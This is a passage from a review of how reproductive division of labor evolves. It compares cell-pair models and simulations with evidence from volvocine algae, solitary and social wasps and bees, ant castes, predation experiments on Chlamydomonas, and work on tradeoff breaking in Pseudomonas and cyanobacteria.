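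With c = 0.04, a solitary cell reaches its highest rate, 0.866, by making about 1.16 units of each product. In the best pair, each cell makes 4.17 units of a different product, and both reach a rate of 1.45. After sharing, each has 2.08 units of both products at a cost of 2.9. If one cell made these amounts by itself, its cost would be about 55.

In pairs, the generalist optimum becomes a saddle point: the cells' rate falls if both make more or less of everything, but rises if one shifts towards the first product and the other towards the second. Small random fluctuations are enough to make two identical cells start to diverge in production, and each then adjusts its own production to increase its own rate. In simulations, cells also evolved to become stickier and spent most of their lives in pairs, despite a penalty for stickiness.

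This result requires interference. Without the exponential factors, a generalist would reach a rate of about 23, while the specialists would remain at 1.45. By these formulas, the generalist optimum is a saddle point only when c is between about 0.030 and 0.074. At c = 0.02, specialists would reach a rate of 5.8 and generalists only 1.2, but small steps away from the generalist optimum would reduce the rate, so cells might never specialize.

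The two cells in a pair divide metabolic labor but reproduce equally, so neither is sterile. Ispolatov and colleagues suggest that x and y could also stand for reproduction and viability.

### Unequal sharing in a two-celled organism

Pen and Flatt (2021), in *Asymmetry, division of labour and the evolution of ageing in multicellular organisms*, simulated populations of 100,000 two-celled organisms and found that one cell could take over reproduction even when foraging, repairing damage and reproducing all had diminishing returns. Doubling a cell's investment in reproduction from 3 to 6 units, for example, raises its chance of producing an offspring from 26% to only 45%. Each cell divides its resources among the three activities. The cells pool the food they gather, and their genes determine how much each receives.

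When damage did not directly affect survival, both cells put about three quarters of their resources into reproduction and the rest into foraging. When damage could kill them, one cell took over all reproduction and received more of the food, while the other foraged more. In organisms that could replace a dead cell, the sterile cell put everything into foraging and nothing into repair. It accumulated damage and died sooner, and its partner then replaced it.

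Pen and Flatt attribute the split to unequal sharing of food. The best way for a cell to use food depends on how much it has, even when cells face the same tradeoffs. When Pen and Flatt prevented unequal sharing, in a test whose results they did not publish, specialization no longer evolved. The cells were identical at the start, and each cell type became the germ cell in five of ten runs.

In another version of the simulation, the share of damage that cells passed to their offspring could also evolve. In organisms that could replace a dead cell, both cell types then kept reproducing. One type kept all its damage and produced undamaged offspring, while the other passed on slightly more than half. Protecting offspring from damage therefore doesn't always require sterile cells.

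### Agreements, differences and real costs

In these simulations, specialists usually evolve because one job interferes with another or damages the cell that does it. The researchers disagree more about what else is needed, partly because they tested different things. Ispolatov and colleagues emphasize interference, which makes the tradeoff convex. Gavrilets also emphasizes developmental plasticity that carries little fitness penalty, while Pen and Flatt emphasize unequal sharing. Pen and Flatt's result is the main exception to the curvature rule among these simulations, and resembles the earlier cases in which helpers give more to reproducers than they keep.

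All the simulations of clonal groups also let identical cells become different. Goldsby's organisms could use messages and positions, Gavrilets's cells responded to their position, and Pen and Flatt's cells could tell whether they were the mother or the daughter. This plasticity allows cells to take different roles but does not make those roles worthwhile, so it is better understood as a requirement for specialization than as an alternative to a convex tradeoff.

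Simulations can show that a penalty is enough to produce specialists, but not that real organisms face that penalty at the necessary strength. In the dirty-work experiments, sterile cells became common at only two of the five damage levels above zero, and these were neighboring levels that differed tenfold. Determining whether a real cell falls in the corresponding range requires measuring how much its work damages its DNA. Ispolatov and colleagues acknowledge that their interference penalty has no direct empirical basis.

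Some evidence suggests that switching costs exist in nature. *Task switching is associated with temporal delays in Temnothorax rugatulus ants* notes that the idea had little empirical support, and reports delays when workers of this species change tasks. These delays make the explanation more plausible for ants, but they don't establish that specialization evolved because of them. Experienced workers might switch slowly because they are already specialized.

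## Comparing living species: algae, wasps and bees

Biologists can test models and simulations against living species. They can measure how fast organisms with sterile members multiply, and trace on a family tree when sterility evolved. Green algae are the easiest place to start because they vary widely in size and in their share of sterile cells.

### How much growth sterile cells cost

An organism spends cell divisions on its soma as well as its germ cells, but the soma dies with it. Zhang, Libby, Burnetti, Herron and Ratcliff work out what this costs in *The fitness costs of reproductive specialization scale inversely with organismal size*. Their organism starts as one cell and reaches N cells after log₂N rounds of division. A fraction p of its cells are germ cells, each of which founds a new organism, and the rest die. The number of organisms is therefore Np times larger after each generation.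 With one round of division as the unit of time, the population's growth rate is

r = ln(Np)/log₂N = ln 2 × (1 + ln p/ln N).

If every cell is a germ cell, p = 1 and r = ln 2, so the population doubles with each round of division whatever the size of the organism. Soma reduces this maximum growth rate by the fraction

−ln p/ln N.

With 10% germ cells, the loss is 50% for an organism of 100 cells, 25% for one of 10,000 and 16.7% for one of a million.

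This is because an organism that discards 90% of its cells shrinks tenfold once per generation, which cancels about 3.3 doublings whatever its size. A 100-cell organism has about 6.6 doublings per generation, so it loses half of them, while a million-cell organism has about 20 and loses a sixth. The formula assumes exponential population growth, which Zhang and colleagues consider the situation where soma is the greatest disadvantage.

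A rough check of the formula uses *Volvox aureus*, which has eight germ cells among about 2,048, so p is 1/256. A colony of this size takes 11 doublings to build, and discarding the soma cancels eight of them. *V. aureus* should therefore grow at 3/11 of the rate it would reach if all its cells were germ, or 3.7 times more slowly. Its actual growth rate is a third to a quarter of that of *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. The match is good, but it covers only one species, and the two growth rates come from separate studies. The comparison also assumes that *Volvox* cells without soma would double as fast as *Chlamydomonas* cells.

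### When sterile cells improve survival

To find out when soma is worth its cost, Zhang and colleagues add a source of stress that strikes once every T rounds of division. A fraction s_g of organisms would survive each episode if they were all germ, and a larger fraction s_s if they were all soma. Survival changes in a straight line between the two. Since an organism goes through log₂N/T episodes per generation, its expected number of offspring is

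Np × (s_g p + s_s(1 − p))^(log₂N/T).

The germ share that maximizes growth is

p* = (s_s/(s_s − s_g))/(1 + log₂N/T),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Some soma is worthwhile when T is shorter than a critical interval, (s_s/s_g − 1) × log₂N. This interval is longer for larger organisms. They take more rounds of division to develop, so they face more stress per generation, but they pay for their soma only once per generation.

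For example, if soma doubles the chance of surviving an episode from 40% to 80%, the critical interval is log₂N, exactly one generation. With an episode every 10 rounds of division, the best organisms have the following shares of soma:

| Cells | Rounds of division per generation | Best share of soma |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 0% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0% |
| 32,768 | 15 | 20% |
| About 1 million | 20 | 33% |
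| About 1 billion | 30 | 50% |

Soma also makes it worthwhile to be large. Organisms without soma grow equally fast at every size, but for those with soma, its drawback shrinks as size increases. Larger organisms can therefore support more soma, which makes it worthwhile to be even larger. The model includes no penalty for size, such as weight or a shortage of nutrients, so nothing in it stops this feedback.

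In the model, sterile cells benefit large groups even without a convex tradeoff, because survival rises linearly with the share of soma. But the model includes only two kinds of cell. If it also included generalists, they would do as well as the best mixture on a straight tradeoff and better on a concave one, as in the basic model. So the model explains why large organisms should put more effort into survival, but the tradeoff's curvature still affects whether sterile cells are the best way to do it.

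### Size and soma in algae

Zhang and colleagues also compared 18 volvocine species that have soma. After accounting for shared ancestry, they found that the share of germ cells falls with colony size N as N^−1.2, and that size explains 95% of the variation. Within *Volvox* alone (12 species), the share falls as N^−1.14.

As they point out, the regression alone doesn't test the cost formula. The formula predicts growth from p and N, but the regression includes no growth rates and shows only which combinations of p and N have evolved. The trend implies that larger species lose roughly the same proportion of their growth as smaller ones. The larger species seem to have used the savings from size to add soma instead of growing faster.

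The fit is close partly because the germ share is calculated by dividing by N, the total number of cells. If every species had exactly eight germ cells, the germ share would be 8/N, which fits N^−1 perfectly. The survival model also predicts a much weaker trend than the observed one. Between 2,000 and 50,000 cells, with everything else equal, its best germ share falls by at most 30%, whereas N^−1.14 implies an almost 40-fold fall, so something else must account for most of the difference between species.

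The most likely candidates are the weight and nutrient needs of large colonies. *The Evolutionary Ecology of Multicellularity*, a 2013 talk by Solari, presents a model by Solari, Kessler and Goldstein that includes both. In this model, the cost of soma already falls with colony size in the same way as in the 2026 model, but the model also includes the resources a colony needs to build its offspring. A colony of 128 identical cells has to produce 128 daughters of 128 cells each, or 16,384 cells. If three quarters of its cells are sterile, it produces 32 daughters and needs only 4,096 cells.

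This much soma cancels two of the colony's seven doublings, or 29% of its growth rate, according to the cost formula. But the sterile cells still help gather resources for a brood that needs only a quarter as much as it would without soma. In the model, a colony's cells grow more slowly when demand exceeds supply, so soma can increase growth overall by reducing demand.

Swimming becomes harder with size too, because each cell delivers less force in a larger colony. Solari reports that a colony's weight in water also rises slightly faster than its number of cells, N, scaling as N^1.08, so each unit of force has to carry about 3.3 times as much weight in a 2,000-cell colony as in a 32-cell one. Young colonies of the larger species still swim faster, because drag rises more slowly than force. *Volvox barberi, the fastest swimmer of the Volvocales (Chlorophyceae)* reports that *V. barberi* swims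 at about 600 micrometers per second, the highest speed on record for the group, and fits the trends found in smaller *Volvox* species.

Comparisons between species can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between them. Herron, Ghimire and colleagues (2014), in *Fitness trade-offs and developmental constraints in the evolution of soma*, reduced this problem by selecting for colony size within one species, *Pleodorina starrii*. They kept some populations in still water and others in stirred water, where swimming should matter less. After about 40 generations, the largest colonies from still water had more soma than those from stirred water, as the swimming explanation predicts.

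Size itself had a less regular effect. Among colonies of 16 to 64 cells, larger ones had a higher share of soma, as they do across species, but colonies of four and eight cells had the highest shares of all. Herron and colleagues suspect that a developmental constraint stops very small colonies from reaching the best share, so a living species may not have the amount of soma that suits it best.

The first groups may have formed for reasons unrelated to these tradeoffs or to specialization. In a chapter of *The Evolutionary Ecology of Multicellularity*, Solari, Galzenati and Kessler (2015) compared *Chlamydomonas* with *Gonium*, whose colonies have up to 16 cells. They found support for the idea that protection from predators was an early advantage of living in groups, but no evidence that the first groups swam or took up nutrients better than single cells.

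### The doubling requirement

In wasps and bees, the first groups with a division of labor may have been as small as a mother and one daughter. Their ancestors were solitary, and each female both laid eggs and brought food to the nest for her young. Eusocial species, in the broad sense, are those in which some females mainly reproduce and others mainly help. Field (2025), in *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality*, asks why the first helpers would have specialized when their bodies were no different from those of solitary females.

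Suppose a daughter takes over all the provisioning and her mother only lays eggs. To raise as many young as two independent females, the mother must lay twice as many eggs as a lone female, and the daughter must bring in twice as much food. If both jobs take equal effort, the pair will raise exactly as many young as two independent females when the tradeoff is a straight line, more when it is convex, and fewer when it is concave.

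A solitary female might struggle to double either the number of eggs she lays or the amount of food she gathers. Insect eggs are large and take a lot of resources to produce, and solitary females usually have only one or two mature eggs in their ovaries at a time. A forager has limited daylight, wears out her wings, and risks meeting predators whenever she leaves the nest. She may also be unable to convert resources already committed to her ovaries into fuel for flight.

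However, many solitary females lay eggs in each other's nests when they can, which implies some spare laying capacity. A full-time forager might also become more efficient by learning where food is and by avoiding the hormonal changes of switching between foraging and egg production. Field thinks partial specialization is the more likely first step, partly because studies of birds suggest very large changes in reproductive effort are harmful.

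The pair doesn't have to double its output if living together has other benefits. If a helper dies young, her nestmates can finish raising the brood, and an occupied nest is easier to defend. A female is also, on average, as closely related to her full siblings as to her own offspring, so even a slight ecological advantage should be enough for helping to evolve. Yet only a small proportion of nest-building wasps and bees are eusocial. Disease and greater visibility to enemies could explain part of this, and Field proposes that the difficulty of specializing explains another part.

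### When the two jobs cost different amounts

Jeremy Field and others had earlier estimated that a female solitary digger wasp uses about half as many resources to produce an egg as to provision the young that hatches from it. She therefore uses a third of her resources for eggs and two thirds for food. She could lay three times as many eggs if she put all her resources into laying, but could provide only 50% more food if she put them all into provisioning.

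The table gives the consequences for different groups. One unit of eggs or food is the amount a solitary female produces, and each young wasp needs one unit of each.

| Group | Eggs | Food | Young raised | Young per female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent females | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One egg-layer, one provisioner | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| One egg-layer, two provisioners | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
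| One provisioner, one female that lays and forages | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The pair of full specialists loses a quarter of its young, because half of its eggs have no food. Surplus eggs add nothing here, although they would partly make up for a shortage of food in the basic model, where group fitness is a product.

Field suggests two remedies, shown in the last two rows of the table. The group can have more members in the more demanding job, or the egg-layer can keep doing some of the foraging. According to Field, a division of labor with a part-time reproducer is never the end point in Cooper and West's 2018 model, but it might be an intermediate stage, and it occurs in small groups of paper wasps that start a nest together.

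Both remedies only bring the group's output back to that of independent females, because the example assumes that resources transfer without loss, which is a straight-line tradeoff. To do better, the group needs some gain in efficiency or safety. It can also fail in the opposite way, when it has so many helpers that one queen can't produce enough young for them to feed.

The mismatch should be smaller where food is easier to bring home. Some wasps catch small prey, and bees collect pollen in loads they can carry. Provisioning then probably takes less effort relative to producing eggs, so one helper comes closer to supplying one egg-layer.

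### Partners that don't respond

Even a well-matched pair gains nothing if one partner doesn't adjust to what the other does. A daughter might start bringing food to her mother's nest while her mother keeps foraging, or a mother might stop foraging while her daughter lays her own eggs instead of feeding her mother's young. Solitary insects had no reason to evolve suitable responses to a helper.

Mud-dauber wasps stock a cell with all the food an offspring will need before the egg hatches. In experiments by Elgar and Jebb (1999), which Field describes, mothers didn't replace food that the researchers removed. They seemed to supply a fixed amount without checking what was already there, so they might also fail to notice if a daughter had added food.

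Sand wasps of the genus *Ammophila* feed their young gradually, and females at least partly replaced food that researchers removed. But sometimes one female replaces another's egg with her own, and both then provision the same offspring. Each brings as much food as she would alone, and the offspring grows heavier than usual. If each addition of food benefits an offspring less than the last, the two females could have raised more young by spreading the food over several offspring. Field thinks each female may judge the amount of food by her own effort, which works only when she provisions alone.

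Other animals seem better prepared to divide work. Normally solitary ant queens, sweat bees and carpenter bees divide tasks to some extent when researchers make them share a nest. But ant queens live in colonies later in life, sweat bees have social ancestors, and both kinds of bee sometimes nest socially, so this behavior may have evolved after social life began. In many birds, both parents already feed the young, so a breeder has rules for adjusting to its partner's food deliveries. Young ambrosia beetles and some young termites eat the nest or fungus growing in it, so adults don't need to coordinate deliveries.

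### Poor breeders as helpers

According to the subfertility hypothesis, the first helpers were females who would have had few offspring anyway. This is an insect version of the case in which members differ before they specialize. The table adapts Field's hypothetical numbers for a daughter who can breed alone or help her mother. Without help, the mother would raise 10 young. Each score is half the number of young that the daughter raises alone or adds to her mother's brood, because she shares half her genes, on average, with both her offspring and her full siblings.

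| Daughter | Young if she breeds alone | Young she adds by helping | Score alone | Score helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor breeder, good helper | 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Equally poor at both | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Poor breeder, worse helper | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |

Low fecundity alone does not make helping worthwhile. The daughter must be better at helping than at breeding, and nobody has tested whether small or infertile females are. In other animals, individuals in poor condition tend to do badly at most things. If provisioning takes more resources than egg-laying, as it does in the digger wasp, a weak female may be especially unsuited to it.

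The hypothesis is more plausible for guarding, since a small female may keep ants out of the nest just as well as a large one. It might also apply to females that can still forage after a parasite has damaged their ability to reproduce.

A mother gains more from a daughter's help than the daughter does, because a mother is twice as closely related to her offspring as to her grandchildren. In the second row, the daughter scores the same whether she helps or breeds alone, but her mother scores 2.5 if the daughter helps and 1.25 if the daughter breeds alone. Selection might therefore favor mothers that raise small daughters, which gain little by leaving. Field objects that this can't usually explain how helping began, because underfed daughters must already be able to respond by helping.

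### Colony size in ants

Ants evolved a division of labor long ago, and species now differ in whether their workers can reproduce. In *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026) classified 546 ant species by which offspring their workers are physically able to produce. Workers are completely sterile in 42% of species. In 47% they can produce only sons, which in ants develop from unfertilized eggs, and in 11% they can produce both sons and daughters.

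Workers' actual behavior is more uniform. In 95% of the 522 species with suitable data, workers have no offspring while the colony has a queen and functions normally. Turner and colleagues infer that workers of the common ancestor also left reproduction to the queen, although they could probably still mate and lay eggs. The inference that they could still do so is weak, because the model gives full reproductive ability a probability of 0.59, with a credible interval from below 0.01 to 0.97.

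In the reconstruction, complete worker sterility evolved about 17 times and disappeared about 20 times. Workers usually became sterile in steps, first producing fewer young of both sexes, then only sons, then none.

Larger colonies seem to have favored some of these changes. In larger colonies, workers more often lost the ability to produce daughters, and queens more often became much larger than workers. In the driver ant *Dorylus nigricans*, a queen's head is seven times as wide as that of the smallest workers, which suggests a body about 350 times the volume. But Turner and colleagues found no link between colony size and the evolution of complete sterility. When they reconstructed colony sizes at the points where workers changed, the differences were in the expected direction but weren't statistically significant.

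One of their analyses suggests that larger colonies favored less fertile workers, which in turn favored larger colonies, although a statistical model of 44 species is modest evidence for this. The feedback resembles the one between size and soma in the algae.

The evidence is stronger for specialization among workers. Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, analyzed data from 794 ant species. About 76% of species have only one physical type of worker, but multiple types have evolved at least 27 times. The ancestors of species with several types had colonies of roughly 1,000 workers, compared with about 280 for the others. Ferguson-Gow, Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *Colony size predicts division of labour in attine ants*, found that both kinds of specialization increase with colony size in that group of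 ants.

The pattern doesn't seem to extend to bees and wasps. Vespine wasps, the group that includes hornets and yellowjackets, have no multiple worker castes, and among bees only some stingless species have them. Bell-Roberts and colleagues mention a powerful sting and the constraints of flight as possible reasons, but there are too few independent cases for a good test.

Researchers have several explanations for the effect of colony size, and most do not require a convex tradeoff. A worker in a colony of ten has a reasonable chance of replacing a queen that dies, so she would lose something by giving up her ovaries, while a worker in a colony of 10,000 would lose almost nothing. Larger colonies may also have more kinds of work to do. *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* (Taborsky, Fewell and colleagues, 2025) notes that chance changes in the demand for labor affect small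 groups more, so their members have to switch tasks more often. Of these explanations, only the last involves a loss, from switching tasks, that could itself make the tradeoff convex.

### The missing ancestors

Data on living ants, bees and wasps can't show the tradeoff curve that the first helpers faced. All the ants in these comparisons descend from an ancestor that already had queens and workers. Even in wasps and bees without physical castes, helping evolved more than 20 million years ago, so queens and workers have had time to adapt to it.

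These adaptations change the curve. A modern queen can lay enough eggs to keep many workers busy, and in many such species the number of young rises in proportion to the number of workers. Field sees no reason to think a female from a solitary species could already have doubled or trebled her output. A curve plotted through a modern queen and a modern worker could therefore be strongly convex even if it was straight or concave when helping began. Convexity would then be a result of specialization rather than its original cause. The same difficulty applies to *Volvox*, whose somatic and germ cells have had a long time to diverge.

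Solitary species are a better guide to the ancestors of eusocial species, but their tradeoffs are largely unmeasured. Field proposes repeatedly removing a solitary female's eggs to see how many more she can lay, comparing the demands of producing eggs and gathering food in more species, and giving a female food from other nests to see whether she accepts it and forages less. The best subjects would be close relatives of eusocial groups, such as potter wasps, which are related to paper wasps and hornets. Even these are imperfect substitutes for the ancestors, because solitary species have also continued to evolve.

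## Laboratory evolution: measuring the tradeoff and breaking it

Experimental evolution avoids the problem of missing ancestors, because researchers can start with a single-celled species and follow its descendants. *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* suits this work because it probably never had a multicellular ancestor and it resembles the single-celled ancestors of *Volvox* and its relatives. Bernardes, John and colleagues (2021) used it in *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* to test whether the tradeoff between survival and reproduction is convex, which they say nobody had done before.

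### Algae with and without a predator

Bernardes and colleagues split each of ten strains between two flasks and added rotifers, microscopic animals that eat algae, to one flask of each pair. For six months they replaced about half of each culture with fresh medium every 7 to 10 days. They then isolated 8 to 12 clones per flask and grew them under standard conditions for at least 20 generations, so that any remaining differences would be heritable.

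Cell groups made up 49 of the 97 isolates from flasks with predators and 15 of the 112 from flasks without. Isolates from the same flask may share a mutation, so comparing strains is safer. Groups evolved in all ten strains with predators and in four without. The cells in these groups stay attached after dividing. Rotifers multiplied more slowly when they fed on groups, but the groups also grew more slowly than single cells.

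Other strains may form groups less readily. In *Genetic Predisposition Toward Multicellularity in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, multicellular forms arose in only 4 of 12 populations under predation, and all descended from two of the founding strains.

Bernardes and colleagues estimated that their experiment lasted about 500 generations, based on a doubling time of nine hours under ideal conditions. But replacing half a culture every 7 to 10 days requires only one doubling each time, or 18 to 26 in six months. The algae must also have doubled to replace cells that died or were eaten by rotifers, but the total could still be far below 500.

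### Which way the curve runs

To estimate the tradeoff, Bernardes and colleagues used an isolate's growth rate as the measure of its reproduction. They inferred its survival from the growth of rotifers that fed on it, taking slower rotifer growth to mean better survival. They then fitted the curve y = ax^b, where y is algal growth and x is rotifer growth, and classed it as convex if b was negative and concave if b was positive.

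| Isolates | Exponent b |
|---|---|
| All cell groups | −0.56 ± 0.24 |
| All single cells | −0.34 ± 0.10 |
| Cell groups, with predators | −0.52 ± 0.28 |
| Single cells, with predators | No significant relationship |
| Cell groups, without predators | Too few to fit |
| Single cells, without predators | −0.47 ± 0.12 |

They concluded that the tradeoff is convex, and that it is more convex after evolution with predators. The exponents give little support to the second claim, since −0.52 and −0.47 are almost the same given their margins of error.

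The direction of the curve is a more basic problem. With a negative b, algal growth falls as rotifer growth rises, so the best-defended algae would also grow fastest, which is the opposite of a tradeoff. Swapping the axes doesn't help, because the curve would still slope downward.

Other evidence suggests that defense does come at the expense of growth. On average, groups were better defended and grew more slowly. *Change in prey genotype frequency rescues predator from extinction* describes two *C. reinhardtii* isolates from a selection experiment that differ in the same way. One clumps, resists rotifers and grows slowly, while the other lives mostly as single cells, has little defense and grows faster. Perhaps Bernardes and colleagues converted rotifer growth into a measure of survival before fitting the curve, and the published formula omits this step.

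Whether the tradeoff appears convex or concave can depend on how rotifer growth is converted into algal survival. Suppose algal growth equals r^0.56, where r is rotifer growth on a scale from 0 to 1. If survival is 1/r, algal growth is survival^−0.56, which is convex. If survival is 1 − r, algal growth is (1 − survival)^0.56, which is concave. To choose between these conversions, researchers would need to know how many algae survive at each level of rotifer growth.

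DynaTrait's *Progress report for project 1.02 and 2.02 (as of October 2021)* (2021), which covers the research program that included this experiment, describes a similar sensitivity. The tradeoff among six isolates was convex or straight depending on which traits the researchers used to represent defense and competitive ability, but the isolates' ranking stayed the same.

The measure of reproduction is also unclear. According to the methods section, the researchers measured the algae's growth in the presence of a fixed population of rotifers. If so, the figure for reproduction already includes losses to predators. DynaTrait instead calls it the maximum growth rate.

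### Why the fit could not find a concave tradeoff

Even with the axes the right way round, this method could not have identified a concave tradeoff. The second derivative of ax^b is ab(b − 1)x^(b − 2). When a is positive and b is negative, this is always positive, so every falling curve of this form is convex. When b is positive, the curve rises, so there is no tradeoff. The formula can't produce a straight falling line either. The statistical test was whether b differed from zero, which shows whether the two measures are related but not which way the curve bends.

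Bernardes and colleagues' criterion would misclassify the concave curve in the first section's table as convex. At fecundities of 1, 2 and 3, the curve's viabilities are 11, 9 and 6. A power law fitted to these three points explains 89% of the variation and has an exponent of about −0.5, close to those in their study.

A fairer test would use a family of curves that can bend either way. If v and b are expressed as fractions of their maximum values, one such family is v^k + b^k = 1, which is convex when k is below 1, straight when k is 1 and concave when k is above 1. Researchers could estimate k and check whether it differs from 1 by more than the margin of error.

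A better fit would still not give the curve the theory needs. The isolates differ in their founding strain and mutations, but the theory concerns the options open to one cell in a group, whose genes stay the same whether it becomes germ, soma or a generalist. The curve v(b) is also an upper limit, so it should follow the upper edge of the data, whereas a fitted average runs through the middle. A convex curve across isolates might help predict which strains can coexist, but it can't show that a group would gain by dividing labor.

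No division into germ and soma evolved in the experiment. Bernardes and colleagues compare the groups to soma and single cells to germ, because single cells could start the next generation. Some isolates contained both groups and single cells, but it is unclear whether the single cells were a stage in a life cycle or fragments of groups. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't design the experiment to test whether such a mixture is fitter.

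They also sequenced one group-forming isolate and one single-celled isolate from each of nine strains. The group-forming isolates shared 181 genetic variants that the single-celled ones lacked. Some were in genes for the extracellular matrix, which may hold the groups together. Others were in genes linked to nutrient uptake and the response to carbon dioxide, and Bernardes and colleagues suggest that these variants reduce the disadvantages of living in a group. If so, evolution changed the tradeoff as well as the algae's position on it. But the researchers compared the isolates with a reference genome rather than with their ancestors, so they can't tell whether a variant arose in the groups or in the single cells.

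### Changing the value of soma

Herron and colleagues selected *Pleodorina starrii* for colony size. Their experiment bears more directly on the question of germ and soma because this species already has soma. The largest colonies had more soma if they had evolved in still water, where swimming should matter more, than if they had evolved in stirred water.

The difference was small, however. According to Herron's *Pleodorina study featured on NAI website*, 64-celled colonies averaged 24.7 somatic cells in still water and 23.3 in stirred water, or 39% and 36% of the colony. Herron describes the results as mixed. Some responses to selection on size were not statistically significant, and a few went in the wrong direction. Whether the water was still or stirred seemed to matter more than selection on size.

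The experiment by Herron and colleagues tests whether soma responds to the value of swimming. They did not measure a tradeoff curve, and a straight, convex or concave tradeoff could produce such a response. The experiment is more informative about what prevents a species from reaching its best mix of cells.

Some genotypes produced colonies of every size from 4 to 64 cells in the same culture. The colonies of four and eight cells averaged 50% soma, although they probably gained little from extra swimming power. Herron (2009), in *Evolution of Multicellularity and Cellular Differentiation in the Volvocine Algae*, concludes that a constraint in this species stops the share of soma from changing independently in colonies of different sizes. Selection for more soma in large colonies might therefore also increase it in small ones. The basic model does not include such constraints.

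The line between species with and without soma is also less sharp than it looks. *Plasticity and the evolution of group-level regulation of cellular differentiation* reports that *Eudorina elegans*, usually described as undifferentiated, can develop soma-like cells in response to its environment, though a smaller share of colonies does so under standard conditions. An environmental cue could therefore have produced different cell types before soma became a permanent part of development. This doesn't yet show that the coordination needed for some kinds of specialization came first, because it is unclear whether single cells respond to the cue on their own or the colony regulates the response.

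### Moving along a tradeoff, then breaking it

In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022), Pierrick Bourrat, Guilhem Doulcier and colleagues propose that newly formed multicellular groups first adapt by moving along the tradeoff they inherited from single cells. In their account, rarer mutations later break the tradeoff, so that groups reach combinations of traits that their ancestors could not.

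The model begins with a strict tradeoff, in which a cell divides its effort between growth and the survival of its group. A solitary cell does best by putting all its effort into growth, while a cell in a group does best by putting some into survival. Once groups form, selection therefore favors more survival and less growth.

Bourrat and colleagues then allow mutations to affect the two traits separately, but with a correlation of −0.9. If the effects on both traits are equally large on average, about 86% of mutations improve one trait at the expense of the other, 7% worsen both and 7% improve both. Under equally strong selection, the population then moves 19 times as fast along the original tradeoff as away from it. It therefore adjusts quickly along the tradeoff at first, then slowly breaks it. In real organisms, the quick period may be very short or absent if mutations that improve both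 traits happen to come first.

Their experimental example is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, in which mutations make cells stick together and form mats. In a 2014 experiment, Hammerschmidt and others put mats through repeated cycles with a soma-like phase and a germ-like phase. Most evolved lineages became better at persisting as groups but contained fewer cells than their ancestors, as expected from a tradeoff.

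Two lineages persisted better without losing cells. They had evolved a genetic switch that let them move quickly and predictably between the two phases. The switch depended on *mutS*, a gene involved in repairing errors in copied DNA, and Bourrat and colleagues tentatively suggest that a higher mutation rate helped these lineages acquire rare improvements. Knowing the mechanism strengthens the case that the lineages broke the tradeoff, since two unusual data points alone could be due to chance. Bourrat and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better statistical methods for recognizing a broken tradeoff.

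Their other example is the conflict between photosynthesis and nitrogen fixation in cyanobacteria. They compared five species:

- *Cyanothece* and *Crocosphaera*, which are single-celled, and *Plectonema*, which forms simple filaments, photosynthesize by day and fix nitrogen at night. In each of them, one activity is high when the other is low.
- *Trichodesmium* does both at once, in different cells that look the same, and reaches moderate levels of each.
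- *Anabaena oscillarioides*, which has specialized heterocysts, does better at both than *Trichodesmium*.

In the last two species the activities rise and fall together, which Bourrat and colleagues interpret as a sign of a broken tradeoff. Because they standardized measurements from separate studies before comparing them, differences in level between the species are less certain than this difference in pattern. The comparison also depends on measuring activity at one moment, since over a full day the species that alternate also do both.

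### A broken tradeoff is not a convex one

The cyanobacteria show why these two ideas are easy to confuse. Nitrogenase is still sensitive to oxygen in *Anabaena*, so every cell still faces the conflict between photosynthesis and nitrogen fixation. The filament does both well because different cells do them and share the products. A group can therefore appear to break a tradeoff even though each of its cells is still limited by the same convex curve.

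On the convex curve √v + √b = 1, for example, a generalist with equal viability and fecundity has 0.25 of each, while two opposite specialists average 0.5 of each. A plot of group averages would therefore show a point far above the cells' curve, although the curve had not moved.

If a mutation does change what a cell can do, its effect on specialization depends on which part of the tradeoff curve it raises. The table gives the fitness of a pair of cells that pool everything.

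| Change to the curve √v + √b = 1 | Two generalists | Two opposite specialists |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.25 | 1 |
| A generalist can now supply 0.6 of each | 1.44 | 1 |
| A sterile cell can now supply 2 units of viability | 0.25 | 2 |

In the middle row, breaking the tradeoff removes the advantage of specialists, because one cell can now do both jobs well. In the last row, it doubles the specialists' fitness. Whether a group will divide labor therefore still depends on the shape of the new curve and on how members share, so knowing that a tradeoff has been broken isn't enough to predict it.

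### Is breaking a better marker?

Bourrat and colleagues want to judge whether groups have become individuals in their own right by comparing traits instead of fitness. They object to the idea of fitness transfer, but they also have practical reasons. To compare the fitness of cells and groups fairly, researchers have to measure both over the same period and in the same environment, which was almost impossible in the *Pseudomonas* experiment. It is easier to count cells and record which mats persist.

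Looking for broken tradeoffs can also reveal changes that other methods miss. A common sign of group adaptation is that cells get worse at living alone. We expect this decline while evolution moves along an inherited tradeoff, but a mutation that improves both traits need not harm a solitary cell.

The reviewers of *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, whose comments appear with the paper, raised two main objections. One is that organisms often break tradeoffs without becoming parts of a larger individual. A reviewer gave the example of a foraging behavior that could ease a tradeoff for zebras without making their herd an organism.

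The other objection is that groups can adapt without breaking any tradeoff. The editor, Will Ratcliff, pointed to snowflake yeast, whose cells stay attached after dividing. These yeast evolved longer cells, which make larger clusters but grow more slowly. The change helps the group and harms solitary cells, as movement along a tradeoff would. Ratcliff considers it good evidence that selection is acting on groups.

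Bourrat and colleagues accept in the published version that a broken tradeoff is not enough by itself to identify a new individual. They argue that it is informative when groups have already formed and persist, and researchers know what limited the original cells. They also allow that groups might benefit from a division of labor as soon as they form, if their cells can already develop in different ways. With these limits, a broken tradeoff seems useful as one sign of a new individual, alongside a decline in the cells' ability to live alone, but the snowflake yeast show that it should not be required.

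### Telling the three routes apart

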